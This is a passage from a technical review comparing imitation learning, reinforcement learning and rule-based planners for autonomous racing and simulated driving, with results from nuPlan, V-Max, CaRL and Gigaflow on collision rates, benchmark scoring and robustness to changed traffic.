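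Reinforcement learning had the highest success rate in every setting where the methods differed. From the start line on the wet road, it reached the goal more than 1.5 times as often as DAgger, which did better than plain imitation. But when the researchers tested single decisions from random positions, the controllers trained by plain imitation chose the optimal action most often. They also chose fewer fatal actions, which make a crash unavoidable.

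Gros and colleagues attribute this to the states each policy visits. The shortest path passes close to the walls, where one wrong action causes a crash. The reinforcement learning policy took more steps to reach the goal but seems to have avoided places where its mistakes would matter. The wet road makes the short path even more dangerous. If a path along a wall requires five consecutive changes of velocity, and each works with probability 0.9, all five work in only $0.9^5$, or 59%, of attempts, however accurately a network copies the demonstrator.

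The reward encouraged this caution. Reaching the goal earned 100 points, a crash lost 50, and the discount factor was 0.99. One extra step reduced the return by about 1 point, while crashing instead of finishing reduced it by about 150, so a one-step detour was worthwhile if it lowered the risk of a crash by roughly 0.7 percentage points. The policy could also train on the wet road, whereas A* looks for a path on which every move works, so the imitators copied solutions to a slightly different problem.

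The two studies reach opposite results because a policy's distance from the wall depended on what it was trained to copy or maximise. In Hamilton's simulator, the demonstrator kept to the middle of the track, while the reward favoured cutting corners. In Racetrack, the demonstrator cut corners, while the reward penalised crashes heavily.

Both studies also found that copying accuracy predicts safety poorly. Some of Hamilton's clones had very low errors on held-out recordings but could not complete a lap, while others with larger errors drove better.

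### Demonstrators that intervene

In *A Benchmark Comparison of Imitation Learning-based Control Policies for Autonomous Racing*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2022) compared four ways of collecting demonstrations: behaviour cloning, DAgger, human-gated DAgger (HG-DAgger) and expert intervention learning (EIL). In HG-DAgger, the demonstrator watches the learner drive and takes over when it goes wrong. EIL also treats the demonstrator's decision not to intervene as a sign that the situation was acceptable.

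Pure pursuit was again the demonstrator, and it took over whenever its speed or steering command differed from the learner's by more than a fixed amount. Each imitator received 20,000 labelled examples. The researchers also trained PPO for 20,000 steps, starting either from a random network or from an imitator trained on 3,000 examples. They then measured how far each policy drove on a new simulated track and in a real car.

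| Training | New simulated track | Real car |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 7.8 m | 6.4 m |
| DAgger | 8.9 m | 8.5 m |
| HG-DAgger | 12.3 m | 37.7 m |
| EIL | 15.9 m | 38.0 m |
| PPO | 12.7 m | 5.3 m |
| Behaviour cloning, then PPO | 151.2 m, full lap | 6.4 m |
| DAgger, then PPO | 86.5 m | 6.3 m |
| HG-DAgger, then PPO | 155.9 m, full lap | 64.1 m, full lap |
| EIL, then PPO | 150.2 m, full lap | 39.5 m |

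Imitation learners trained with interventions got further than those trained by plain cloning, but none finished a lap of either track. Plain DAgger got only one or two metres further than cloning, a far smaller improvement than in Ross and colleagues' kart experiment. Sun and colleagues point out that DAgger gives an untrained learner full control while collecting data, which lowers the quality of the examples.

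The demonstrator's speed also mattered. On the training track, all the imitation methods struggled with a demonstrator that averaged 8.2 m/s, and only EIL produced a policy that completed a lap.

These distances cannot establish a general ranking, because the study gives a single figure per policy, without the number of runs or the spread across seeds, and 20,000 steps is very little training for PPO. The policies had trained on a simulated copy of the real track, made from laser scans, so the second column measures the change from simulation to reality, while the first measures the change of track. Cloning followed by PPO coped with the new track but failed almost immediately on the real car.

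### Cloning and reinforcement learning in one network

Clones have since become much better at handling new tracks. Qiao and colleagues cloned a planner that uses a map and overtakes slower cars. Their clone had no map but remembered recent laser scans, and it learned from about 206,000 examples, ten times as many as in the benchmark by Sun and colleagues. All its examples came from a simulated copy of the Austin circuit. Driving alone, it completed laps of three other circuits at slightly higher speeds than the planner.

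Other cars were a harder test. On each circuit, the car ran 720 eight-second scenarios, starting each one behind a slower opponent that followed a fixed line. The demonstrator had collided in 77 of the 720 scenarios at Austin, and the researchers removed those recordings before training the clone. They then trained the same network further with PPO, rewarding progress and penalizing collisions. The table gives the share of scenarios without a collision.

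| | Demonstrator | Clone | Clone after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austin (training track) | 89.3% | 82.8% | 98.1% |
| Hockenheim | 91.8% | 78.6% | 97.5% |
| Moscow Raceway | 87.2% | 76.7% | 97.1% |
| Nürburgring | 92.8% | 81.5% | 97.9% |
| The three new tracks, with an opponent that reacts | 93.9% | 91.0% | 91.7% |

Reinforcement learning cut the collision rate on the new tracks from about 21% to 2.5%. The clone's main problem was that it had few examples of how to recover after an encounter with another car had pushed it off the demonstrated line. It had already been unsafe at Austin, so the change of track was not the main cause. PPO gave the network practice in recovering from these encounters. If each of the 500 training rounds used every scenario once, PPO training included up to 800 hours of driving, compared with 86 minutes of demonstrations for the clone.

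Against an opponent that steered towards the largest free gap (last row of the table), the PPO version collided in 8.3% of scenarios, more than three times as often as against the opponents it had trained with. Its safety rate against this new opponent was almost the same as the clone's and slightly below the demonstrator's. These scenarios were longer and began with a larger gap, so the new opponent may not explain the whole increase in collisions.

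The PPO version overtook in 85.7% of these scenarios, the demonstrator in 59.6% and the clone in 49.0%. The demonstrator and clone overtook less often partly because they were too slow to catch the fastest opponents, which also made collisions with those opponents unlikely. Per 100 successful overtakes, the PPO version and the demonstrator each had about 10 collisions, and the clone had about 18.

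### How much a crash costs

Hamilton and colleagues thought that a penalty for leaving the middle of the track might have made their reinforcement learning policies safer. Recent racing rewards usually include a penalty for collisions, but its size varies widely. In the reward used by Qiao and colleagues, the penalty equals the reward for 300 metres of progress. In Trumpp, Hoornaert and colleagues (2026), *Efficient Real-World Autonomous Racing via Attenuated Residual Policy Optimization*, it equals the reward for 50 metres. In Siegert, Ghignone and Magno (2026), *Continual-RL for Generalization in Autonomous Racing on the RoboRacer Platform*, it equals the reward for about 40 centimetres.

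Such a small penalty can work because when a crash ends the run, the policy also loses all later rewards. In Siegert and colleagues' simulation, the car earns 10 points per step at half its top speed. With their discount factor of 0.99, continuing at that speed is worth about 1,000 points, while the collision penalty is only 16.

Sivashangaran, Khairnar and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Informed Reinforcement Learning of Spatial Density Velocity Potentials for Map-Free Racing*, rely entirely on this effect. In their method, a crash reduces the expected future reward to zero, with no added collision penalty. They say such a penalty made policies too cautious and worse at handling new tracks. The policy crashed 15,747 times during 20 million training steps. It then drove collision-free laps on new simulated tracks, although its line was 14.6% from the mathematical optimum there, compared with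 0.08% on the training track. On a small real car, it was 12% faster than a human demonstration on new tracks.

The missing penalty therefore doesn't fully explain the crashes in Hamilton's study. Training lasted at most 45,000 steps and stopped once the policy had completed two laps of Porto ten times in a row. If every training run is nearly the same, a car can repeatedly pass a centimetre from a wall without incurring a penalty, however large the penalty is. A policy learns to keep a wider margin only if small errors or disturbances sometimes turn a narrow one into a crash.

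A reward can improve safety even when a controller never drives during training. *From Imitation to Optimization* (Guillen-Perez, 2025) compared cloning with *offline reinforcement learning*, which learns only from recordings and a reward. With the same data and network design, offline reinforcement learning had a collision rate 7.4 times lower than the best clone's in 1,000 unseen traffic scenarios. However, the carefully designed reward gave it information about safe driving that the clone never received.

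### Other changes of condition

Better demonstrations can also improve a cloned policy in new conditions. *RoG-DAgger* (2026), a successor to DAgger, further trained a cloned driving policy called SimLingo. The resulting policy did better than SimLingo in scenarios with unfamiliar objects and layouts, and remained competitive in ordinary ones. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), robot arms trained by different methods to pick and place objects succeeded about equally often under familiar conditions. With new objects or starting positions, success fell sharply for arms trained only to imitate real demonstrations, less when training included simulated demonstrations, and least when it included reinforcement learning in simulation. The study measured task success, so a failure could be a dropped object as well as a dangerous movement.

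Small tests of imitators are still common. *Neural Process-Based Reactive Controller for Autonomous Racing* (2026) compared several imitators with their demonstrator on a new track. Over five recorded laps each, the demonstrator averaged 0.4 collisions per lap, and three imitators without a safety filter averaged 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2. That is two, two, four and six collisions in total, too few to rank the controllers.

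A learned controller may need further training when grip changes. Siegert and colleagues trained policies on four real tracks, then moved the car to a fifth, where the floor had 30 to 39% less grip. After 15 more minutes of training, all three policies were faster than the best classical controller they tested, with an average lap of 10.4 seconds against 11.0. An operator supervised the car and could stop it, and the policies received tyre force estimates from a model fitted to the new floor. The study reports lap times but no crash counts for the real car, so it does not show how dangerous the extra training was.

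## Why do planners that predict human driving well drive badly in simulation?

Researchers often judge a driving planner by how closely its planned path matches what a human driver did next. On nuPlan, a benchmark built from recorded traffic, the planner that matched the human best was among the worst when its plans controlled the simulated car. Small errors accumulate when nothing puts the car back on the human's path. The prediction score also depends heavily on parts of the plan that the car never carries out.

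### How nuPlan tests a planner

*Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) describes nuPlan, a test built from 1,282 hours of human driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. Each scenario starts from a recorded situation and lasts 15 seconds. The planner receives a detailed map and the positions and speeds of everything around the car, so the test leaves out nearly all perception errors. The planner returns a path for the next few seconds, and a separate tracking controller steers a simple model of the car along it.

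In the *open-loop* test, the car repeats the recorded drive whatever the planner proposes. The score depends on how far the planned path differs from the human's in position and heading, up to eight seconds ahead. If the differences are too large, the scenario scores zero.

In the *closed-loop* test, the car follows the plan, and the planner has to deal with the consequences. The other road users can behave in two ways. In *non-reactive* traffic, they repeat their recorded movements. In *reactive* traffic, the vehicles follow the centre of their lane and adjust their speed with the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), while pedestrians and cyclists still repeat the recording. IDM computes a vehicle's acceleration from its speed $v$ and the gap $s$ to the vehicle ahead:

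$$
\frac{dv}{dt} = a - a\,(v/v_0)^{\delta} - a\,(s^*/s)^2,
$$

where $a$ is the maximum acceleration, $v_0$ the target speed, $s^*$ a safe gap and $\delta$ an exponent. Take $a = 1$ m/s², $v_0 = 15$ m/s, $s^* = 10$ m and $\delta = 4$. A car travelling at 10 m/s then accelerates at 0.74 m/s² if the gap is 40 metres, and brakes at 3.2 m/s² if the gap is 5 metres.

The closed-loop score of a scenario is

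$$
\text{score} = \prod_i m_i \times \frac{5\,TTC + 5\,P + 4\,S + 2\,C}{16}.
$$

The fraction averages time to collision, progress, compliance with the speed limit, and comfort, each between 0 and 1. The multipliers $m_i$ cover at-fault collisions, leaving the drivable area, driving against traffic, and failing to make progress. A serious violation sets its multiplier to 0, and some lighter ones set it to 0.5. A car that makes 80% of the expected progress and fails the comfort test, but does everything else correctly, scores 13/16, or 81 points out of 100. The same car scores 0 if it also causes a collision with another vehicle.

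### The best predictor and the best driver

*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) compared planners on 1,118 nuPlan scenarios of 14 types, a set now called Val14.

| Planner | Method | Open-loop score | Closed loop, non-reactive | Closed loop, reactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open | Imitation | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| GC-PGP | Imitation | 83 | 59 | 55 |
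| Urban Driver | Imitation | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| PlanCNN | Imitation | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| IDM | Rules | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid | Rules and imitation | 84 | 93 | 92 |
| Replay of the human's drive | – | 100 | 94 | 80 |

IDM is used here as a planner as well as a model for the traffic. The planner finds a route through the map, follows the centre line and sets its speed with the formula above. Although the method is more than twenty years old, it drove better than all four imitation learners.

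PDM-Open is a small network that Dauner and colleagues trained on about 177,000 samples of human driving. Its only inputs are the centre line for the next 120 metres and the car's own movement over the last two seconds. It has no information about other vehicles, yet it had the highest open-loop score of all the planners. In most recorded scenes, the lane and the current speed are apparently enough to predict roughly where the human will be. A planner that can't detect the vehicle in front will have trouble in traffic, but PDM-Open also had trouble staying on the road. In one scenario, it began to extrapolate its own errors after half a second and eventually drove off the road. This is the compounding of errors described for behaviour cloning. It can't occur in an open-loop test, because the recording always returns the car to the human's path.

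In the same scenario, IDM chose a different lane from the human and stayed safely on the road, but this counts as a large error in the open-loop score. Cautious settings can also improve prediction while making driving worse. When the researchers reduced IDM's maximum acceleration from 1.0 to 0.1 m/s², its open-loop score rose from 38 to 48 and its reactive closed-loop score fell from 77 to 54.

Information about the past can also improve prediction while making driving worse. A version of PDM-Open without the centre line scored 69 in open loop and 51 in reactive closed loop when given only the car's current state. With the past two seconds added, it scored 72 and 38. A plausible explanation is that the network learns to rely on the last action because a human's last action is a good guide to the next one. In closed loop, the network receives its own last action, including any mistake in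 it. PlanCNN, which receives no information about the car's own motion, was the worst predictor and the best driver of the four imitation learners.

PDM-Hybrid gives the clearest evidence about which part of the plan affects how the car drives. It takes the path from the rule-based PDM-Closed and lets a network correct only the points more than two seconds ahead. The tracking controller uses only the first two seconds before the planner makes a new plan, so the car drives exactly as it does with PDM-Closed, but the open-loop score doubles from 42 to 84. Letting the network correct the first two seconds as well raises the open-loop score to 87 but lowers the reactive closed-loop score from 92 to 58.

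Dauner and colleagues describe the two scores as negatively correlated. Across the six planners in the table that use only rules or only imitation, the correlation between the open-loop and reactive scores is about −0.9. But six planners are a small sample, and PDM-Hybrid scores well on both. In the earlier baselines by Karnchanachari and colleagues, one of two imitation learners both predicted better (90 against 52) and drove better in reactive traffic (67 against 46). Accurate prediction therefore doesn't cause bad driving, but it isn't evidence of good driving either.

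The mismatch also occurs among planners that aren't learned. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) tests sixteen planners built from textbook methods, using the objects and road areas detected by UniAD, the camera-based system mentioned earlier. The planner closest to the human's path on recorded drives had an average error of 0.735 metres and a driving score of 34.9 in closed loop on HUGSIM. The planner with the highest HUGSIM score, 41.8, had a larger error of 0.871 metres. Another, with an error of 1.341 metres, scored 35.7. UniAD's own learned planner had an error of 0.947 metres and scored 32.0.

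### PDM-Closed step by step

PDM-Closed extends IDM by trying several ways of driving in a short internal simulation before choosing one. It first searches the map for a sequence of lanes along the route and extracts their centre line. At every planning step it then does the following:

1. It forecasts the other road users for eight seconds, assuming that each keeps its current speed and direction.
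2. It generates 15 proposals, each four seconds long. These combine five target speeds (20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the speed limit) with three lines (the centre line and one metre to either side). IDM sets the speed along each.
3. It simulates how the car would follow each proposal, using the same tracking controller and car model as the benchmark.
4. It scores each simulated drive for traffic rules, progress and comfort, with a function that closely resembles nuPlan's own score.
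5. It selects the proposal with the highest score and extends it to eight seconds.
6. If it expects even this drive to end in a collision within two seconds, it replaces the plan with emergency braking.

If a parked van sticks out into the lane, for example, a car on the centre line has to stop behind it, while a car one metre to the left may get past. If it can, the planner chooses the second proposal because it makes more progress. Using a single target speed would work less well. When Dauner and colleagues adjusted IDM, they found that a single speed was too aggressive in some scenarios and too slow in others.

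Each part contributed to the result. The reactive score fell from 92 to 89 without the sideways shifts, to 88 without the range of speeds and to 86 without the forecast.

PDM-Closed borrows MPC's cycle of predicting, evaluating, executing the beginning of a plan and planning again, but it isn't a standard MPC. It compares 15 ready-made proposals instead of searching over all possible sequences of actions, and it has no terminal set. Collisions lower a proposal's score, but no hard constraint rules them out. PDM-Closed therefore has no guarantee of recursive feasibility, and its results are weak evidence of how a standard MPC would perform.

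Look tested an optimisation planner that is closer to model predictive control. It searches over the controls of a simple car model for three seconds ahead, starting the solver from several initial guesses. It then picks the solution with the lowest objective value among those without a predicted collision. With the map's route as its path, it scored 86.6 on Val14 in non-reactive traffic, above IDM but below PDM-Closed. A sampling planner on the same route, which also picks from a set of candidates, scored 90.0.

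### How much the benchmark favours PDM-Closed

PDM-Closed has an obvious advantage because its scoring function resembles nuPlan's. At every step, it selects the action with the highest predicted score, while an imitation learner is trained to do what a human would have done. Some of the difference between their results could therefore come from their objectives, as in the drone races of Song and colleagues. Look's sampling planner is a partial check because it uses its own cost function instead of a copy of the metric. It came within three points of PDM-Closed on Val14. But Look had chosen its weights by their official score on 84 training scenarios, so it was not independent of the metric either.

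A second concern is that the vehicles in reactive traffic use IDM, which Karnchanachari and colleagues warn may give the IDM planner "an unfair advantage". The same concern applies to PDM-Closed, which builds all its proposals with IDM. If sharing a model with the traffic were the main reason for its success, PDM-Closed should do much worse in non-reactive traffic, where the other vehicles repeat human driving, but it scored 93 there and 92 in reactive traffic. The shared model may still help in individual situations, but it cannot explain the lead over the imitation learners.

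The replay of the human's drive shows why these scores shouldn't be treated as a measure of driving skill. The car makes the same movements in both tests but scores 94 in non-reactive traffic and only 80 in reactive traffic. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the progress component stays at 99.0, while the at-fault collision component falls from 98.8 to 85.6, which accounts for nearly all of the drop. In reactive traffic, the other vehicles are no longer where they were during the human's drive, and the replayed car can't brake to avoid them. PDM-Closed's score of 92 against the replay's 80 therefore doesn't mean that it drives better than a human. Even in non-reactive traffic, the replay scores below 100, partly because the tracking controller sometimes lets the car drift off the recorded path.

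Dauner and colleagues call the replayed vehicles excessively aggressive, because those vehicles ignore the tested car, and they call the IDM vehicles unrealistically passive. Objects can also appear abruptly in front of the tested car if it gets ahead of where the human's car was at that moment, because the sensors on the human's car had not yet recorded them.

The choice of scenarios also affects scores. PDM-Closed never changes lane on purpose, which lowers its score only slightly on Val14. On Test14-hard, a set that other researchers assembled from scenarios in which PDM-Closed did badly, it scores 65.1 in non-reactive traffic and 75.2 in reactive traffic. The Diffusion Planner, an imitation learner that generates paths by gradually removing noise from random ones, scores 76.0 and 69.2. Because this selection biases the set against PDM-Closed, the 11-point deficit in non-reactive traffic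 exaggerates its weakness. The deficit does show, however, that rules that work in ordinary traffic can fail in situations that a learned planner handles.

The rules' success doesn't seem to depend on perfect perception. In Look's HUGSIM tests, nine of the sixteen textbook planners scored higher than UniAD's learned planner when both used the same imperfect detections, six of them by more than two standard errors. In the 80 scenarios where a car stood in the way, UniAD's planner hit it in 31 and the best textbook planner in 13. The best textbook planner had no advantage against cars that steered at the tested car.

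### What reinforcement learning changed

All the learned planners in Dauner and colleagues' comparison were trained by imitation. Jaeger and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning, which can train a planner in closed loop. They trained their policy, CaRL, with PPO and tested it on nuPlan and on CARLA, a simulator with artificial towns.

Earlier driving rewards usually added up many terms for speed, position and direction. Such a sum can have unwanted solutions. With the reward of an earlier policy called Roach, the car earned points for driving at the right speed, which is zero at a red light. Some policies learned to wait at green lights until they turned red, because standing still at a red light was an easy way to earn points. CaRL's reward at step $t$ is instead

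$$
r_t = RC_t \prod_i p_{i,t} - T.
$$

$RC_t$ is the percentage of the route covered in that step. The factors $p_{i,t}$, between 0 and 1, reduce it for lesser violations such as speeding. A collision ends the episode and adds a small penalty, $T = 1$. If the car crashes after 40% of its route, it loses 1 point for the collision and can no longer earn the remaining 60.

This reward gives the policy less guidance, and with small batches of training data it worked worse than Roach's. On 36 CARLA routes with dangerous situations, policies trained with the simple reward had an average driving score of 21 out of 100, compared with 34 for Roach's. With batches four times as large, the simple reward's average rose to 38 and Roach's fell to 2. Large batches allow many simulators to collect data in parallel. Training a version of CaRL for 300 million steps instead of 10 million raised its score from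 31 to 64.

After 500 million training steps, CaRL scored 91.3 on Val14 in non-reactive traffic and 90.6 in reactive traffic. The Diffusion Planner scored 89.6 and 82.7, and PDM-Closed scored 92.8 and 92.1. In reactive traffic, the at-fault collision component of the score was 97.9 for PDM-Closed, 97.1 for CaRL and 93.1 for the Diffusion Planner. If every such collision scores zero, that corresponds to about 23, 32 and 77 collisions in 1,118 scenarios. The difference between PDM-Closed and CaRL could easily be chance, but the Diffusion Planner, which learns by imitation, clearly caused more collisions than either. CaRL took 14 milliseconds per decision, compared with 104 for PDM-Closed.

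However, a lower score in reactive traffic does not always mean more crashes. For PlanTF, another imitation learner, the total score fell from 84.6 to 76.1, but the collision score rose slightly, from 94.2 to 95.2. Jaeger and colleagues note that imitation learners see only human traffic during training and have difficulty adapting to IDM traffic. For PlanTF, this mainly led to slower driving, and its progress score fell from 90.7 to 77.2.

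In CARLA, the rule-based planner PDM-Lite still did best, scoring 73. CaRL scored 64, and PlanT, an imitation learner trained to copy PDM-Lite, scored 62. CaRL hit other vehicles about twice as often as PDM-Lite. But PDM-Lite receives the type and parameters of the dangerous situation ahead, information no real car would have, and its designers wrote special rules for using it. PDM-Lite also drove more slowly, averaging 12.5 km/h against CaRL's 16.4.

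Like PDM-Closed, CaRL pursued an objective very close to the benchmark's score, so its advantage over imitation may come from the reward as well as from closed-loop practice. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) examined Plan-R1, which first learned to imitate human driving and then trained with reinforcement learning on a reward similar to nuPlan's score. After the second stage, its score on Val14 scenarios was 3.4 points higher in non-reactive traffic and 6.7 higher in reactive traffic, and it left the drivable area less often. Its peak jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) also rose, by an average of 0.14 and 0.21 m/s³ respectively. The comfort score barely reflected this, because it only checks whether the motion stays within fixed limits.

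### V-Max and the effect of tuning

*V-Max* (Charraut, Tournaire and colleagues, 2025) tested similar methods in a different simulator, Waymax, with recordings from Waymo's cars. The scenarios last nine seconds, the other road users repeat their recorded movements, and the paper reimplements nuPlan's measures. The table gives percentages of scenarios, using the best of three training seeds for each learned method. *Accuracy* is the share of scenarios without a collision, a departure from the road or a red-light violation.

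| | SAC | PDM-Closed | PPO | Behaviour cloning | Recorded human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 97.44 | 93.40 | 90.75 | 79.42 | 98.06 |
| All collisions | 1.74 | 4.70 | 7.81 | 13.14 | 0.56 |
| At-fault collisions | 1.17 | 1.11 | 5.57 | 4.49 | 0.49 |
| Left the road | 0.74 | 1.44 | 1.14 | 6.92 | 0.75 |

SAC was clearly more accurate than PDM-Closed, but PDM-Closed did slightly better on at-fault collisions. Collisions account for about three quarters of the accuracy gap, and most of PDM-Closed's collisions were not its fault under nuPlan's rules. Those not-at-fault collisions include cases where a replayed car that cannot brake hits the tested car from behind. SAC had trained with such traffic and may have learned to stay out of its way, which is useful in this simulator but less so on a road where other drivers react.

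The table is weak evidence about PPO and behaviour cloning. Charraut and colleagues mainly tuned SAC, and they say limited tuning probably explains the poor results of the other two. CaRL, which outperformed the imitation learners on nuPlan, was trained with PPO, so PPO itself can't be the problem.

To test recovery separately, the researchers added random noise to the car's movement in the first second, before the planner took control. On 294 scenarios, behaviour cloning's accuracy fell from 84.6% to 35.2%, while SAC's fell from 97.4% to 94.5% and PDM-Closed's from 93.5% to 91.5%. Poor tuning may have contributed to behaviour cloning's drop, but the same planner had succeeded in most of these scenarios without the noise. The noise put the car in positions that are rare in human recordings, and only behaviour cloning relied on recorded examples of humans in such positions.

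However, the SAC policy was less accurate on recordings from a dataset it had not been trained on. A policy trained on Waymo's recordings reached 87.7% accuracy on nuPlan's, compared with 95.3% for one trained on nuPlan. A policy trained on nuPlan reached 76.8% on Waymo, compared with 97.3% for one trained on Waymo. Training on both sets gave about 95% on nuPlan and 96% on Waymo. Closed-loop training therefore protects against a policy's own errors more than against a change of roads and traffic.

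### nuPlan results in 2026

By 2026, combinations of learned and rule-based planners had outscored PDM-Closed on Val14. *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) compares several kinds of planner with its own combined system. The table adds results from Look and from Jaeger and colleagues, and gives the highest scores for each type of planner.

| Type of method | Planner | Non-reactive | Reactive |
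|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | PDM-Closed | 92.8 | 92.1 |
| Trajectory optimisation, close to MPC | Look's optimiser on the map route | 86.6 | – |
| Imitation | FlowDrive | 91.2 | 85.4 |
| Reinforcement learning in recorded scenarios | CaRL | 91.3 | 90.6 |
| Reinforcement learning by self-play | GIGAFLOW | – | 93.8 |
| Rules and imitation combined | Mosaic | 95.6 | 94.2 |

The best imitation learner is now within two points of PDM-Closed in non-reactive traffic, down from a 20-point gap in 2023, but its score still drops by about six points when the traffic reacts. *Who Responds When the Driver Is Gone* (2026) reports a larger drop, from 93.0 to 84.1, for Intent2Drive, a system that also takes passengers' wishes into account. *ExecDiffuser* (2026) focuses on how a diffusion planner's proposals become the car's actual movement. Its largest gains over the Diffusion Planner were in reactive traffic,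 with 4.7 points on Val14 and 5.4 on Test14-hard.

On Test14-hard, *MISTY* (2026) reports scores of 80.3 and 82.2 for a learned planner with an added refinement step, compared with 65.1 and 75.2 for PDM-Closed. Look's sampling planner scored 75.3 and 79.3 on the same set without learning. PDM-Closed's low scores therefore reflect a weakness of that planner more than of hand-written planners in general.

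Unusual situations remain difficult for every type of planner. The interPlan benchmark consists of 80 nuPlan scenarios altered to include construction zones, crashed cars and pedestrians who step into the road. In reactive traffic, Mosaic scored 54.1 on this benchmark, PDM-Closed 41.2 and FlowDrive 37.0. PDM-Closed scored zero where crashed cars blocked the way.

Small differences at the top of Val14 mean little for safety. One scenario changes the score by at most 0.09 points, so four or five failures would account for the gap between Mosaic and GIGAFLOW. Le Large and colleagues inspected Mosaic's 16 remaining at-fault collisions and concluded that no planner could have avoided ten of them. Five of those scenarios started in or just before a crash, and the recordings of the other five contained false or unstable detections. In two more of the 16, another vehicle caused the collision, but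 nuPlan's rule counted the tested car as at fault.

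## Does a low collision rate survive a change in the simulated traffic?

A policy that rarely crashes in one kind of simulated traffic can crash often in another. On nuPlan, imitation learners scored lower when IDM vehicles replaced the replayed human traffic. The problem can be worse in reinforcement learning by *self-play*, because the policy also controls the traffic it trains in. Three studies from 2026 tested such policies in other kinds of traffic.

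### Copies of one driver

In self-play, each copy of the policy has its own observations and destination, and the learning algorithm updates the shared network with experience from all the copies. Nobody has to write a traffic model or record human drivers. *TerraZero* (2026) points out that the task also becomes harder without extra design work, because the traffic improves along with the policy.

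Driving depends partly on conventions, though, and a policy trained with copies of itself can settle on one that nobody else follows. Suppose two cars approach each other on a narrow road, and each has to swerve to its left or right. A policy that always swerves left never hits its own copies, so training doesn't correct this. If it meets drivers who always swerve right, it crashes every time. A designer can prevent this habit with a penalty for driving on the wrong side, but less obvious habits are harder to foresee. For example, a policy may learn to pull out into small gaps because its copies always brake.

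### Gigaflow

Gigaflow, the self-play planner that scored 93.8 on Val14, was designed to prevent such habits. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained it with PPO over 1.6 billion km (about 9,500 years) of simulated driving. This took less than ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. The same network controlled up to 150 cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians on a map.

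Each road user received its own random weights for the parts of the reward, such as reaching the goal, avoiding collisions and stopping at red lights. As a result, some drove cautiously, others were likely to run red lights, and a few would drive against the traffic. The network received the weights of the vehicle it was controlling, but not those of the vehicles around it. It therefore could not reliably predict whether an approaching car would brake, and driving that depended on others braking would have led to collisions during training.

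When the other vehicles were copies of itself, the trained policy drove more than 3 million km on average between incidents. In Waymax, where the other vehicles followed a version of IDM, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reviewed all of them and judged that the policy had caused only five. They attributed 104 to the IDM vehicles, some of which swerved into the policy's car, and 78 to scenarios that began with a collision in progress.

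Even by this favourable count, the policy collided much more often than it did among its copies. Each scenario covers less than 100 metres, so the whole test covers at most about 4,400 km. Five at-fault collisions over that distance is a rate of at least one per 880 km. But Waymax also has unfamiliar maps and errors in the recorded data, so the change of traffic explains only part of the difference.

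### The same scenes with different traffic

Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, isolated the effect of traffic by keeping the scenes fixed and changing only the other vehicles. They selected 1,000 highly interactive scenes from Waymo's recordings, with merges, blocked lanes and turns across oncoming traffic. They trained two PPO planners by self-play, each for 100 billion agent steps, or about 317 years of driving. The first was rewarded for reaching the goal and penalized for collisions and for leaving the road. The second had a reward that also covered comfort and position in the lane.

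With the simple reward, the planner's at-fault collision rate when driving among copies of itself was close to zero throughout training. In IDM traffic, the rate was about ten times higher and did not fall steadily as training continued. The gap was even larger with the complex reward. The planners therefore had plenty of training, but with vehicles that behaved too much like them.

The table gives at-fault collision rates for the simple-reward planner and four others. The cautious traffic comes from a separate PPO policy with varied rewards, set to drive slowly and avoid risks. The last column gives the share of scenes in IDM traffic in which each planner reached its goal.

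| Planner | PPO traffic | IDM traffic | SMART traffic | Cautious traffic | Replayed humans | Goal reached (IDM traffic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | 1.5% | 1.7% | 1.5% | 1.9% | 3.6% | 15.4% |
| PDM-Closed | 0.9% | 1.7% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 3.1% | 24.8% |
| PPO, self-play | 0.5% | 4.0% | 4.6% | 5.9% | 21.2% | 80.2% |
| SMART, imitation | 3.5% | 14.3% | 4.3% | 15.3% | 8.7% | 34.0% |
| PDM-Closed with PPO as fallback | 0.9% | 0.5% | 2.9% | 1.7% | 14.6% | 66.7% |

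Whether imitation or reinforcement learning looks safer depends on the traffic. In IDM traffic, SMART (imitation learning) caused more than three times as many collisions as PPO (reinforcement learning). In replayed human traffic, PPO caused more than twice as many as SMART, and in SMART traffic the two were about equal.

The collision rates of the two rule-based planners were at most about twice as high in IDM traffic as in PPO traffic, so IDM traffic isn't simply more dangerous for every planner. PPO's rate rose eightfold, from 5 collisions in 1,000 scenes to 40. SMART's rose fourfold, so self-play is not the only kind of training that makes a planner depend on its traffic. Distelzweig and colleagues suggest that SMART, which learned from recordings of human driving, is poorly calibrated to vehicles that readily yield.

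The rule-based planners have low collision rates partly because they often fail to reach the goal. Per 100 goals reached in IDM traffic, PDM-Closed caused about seven collisions and PPO five. In replayed human traffic, the figures were 15 and 33, so PPO still does worse there after this correction. The hybrid in the last row, which switches to PPO when PDM-Closed finds no acceptable plan, had the lowest rate in IDM traffic but also did badly in replayed human traffic.

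The study trained one network per reward, so the size of the gap could differ with another training seed. But the result is consistent with how the same planner design performed on nuPlan, where a PPO policy trained on that benchmark's maps had a no-collision score of 91.5 in reactive traffic. If every at-fault collision scores zero, about 95 of the 1,118 scenarios had one. Gigaflow had 15 collisions of any kind on the same set, and its developers considered it at fault in none of them.

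Distelzweig and colleagues credit Gigaflow's varied rewards for this robustness. But Gigaflow also trained for about ten times as many steps, with a network about ten times as large, so the two results don't show how much the varied rewards contributed.

### More scenes and a little human driving

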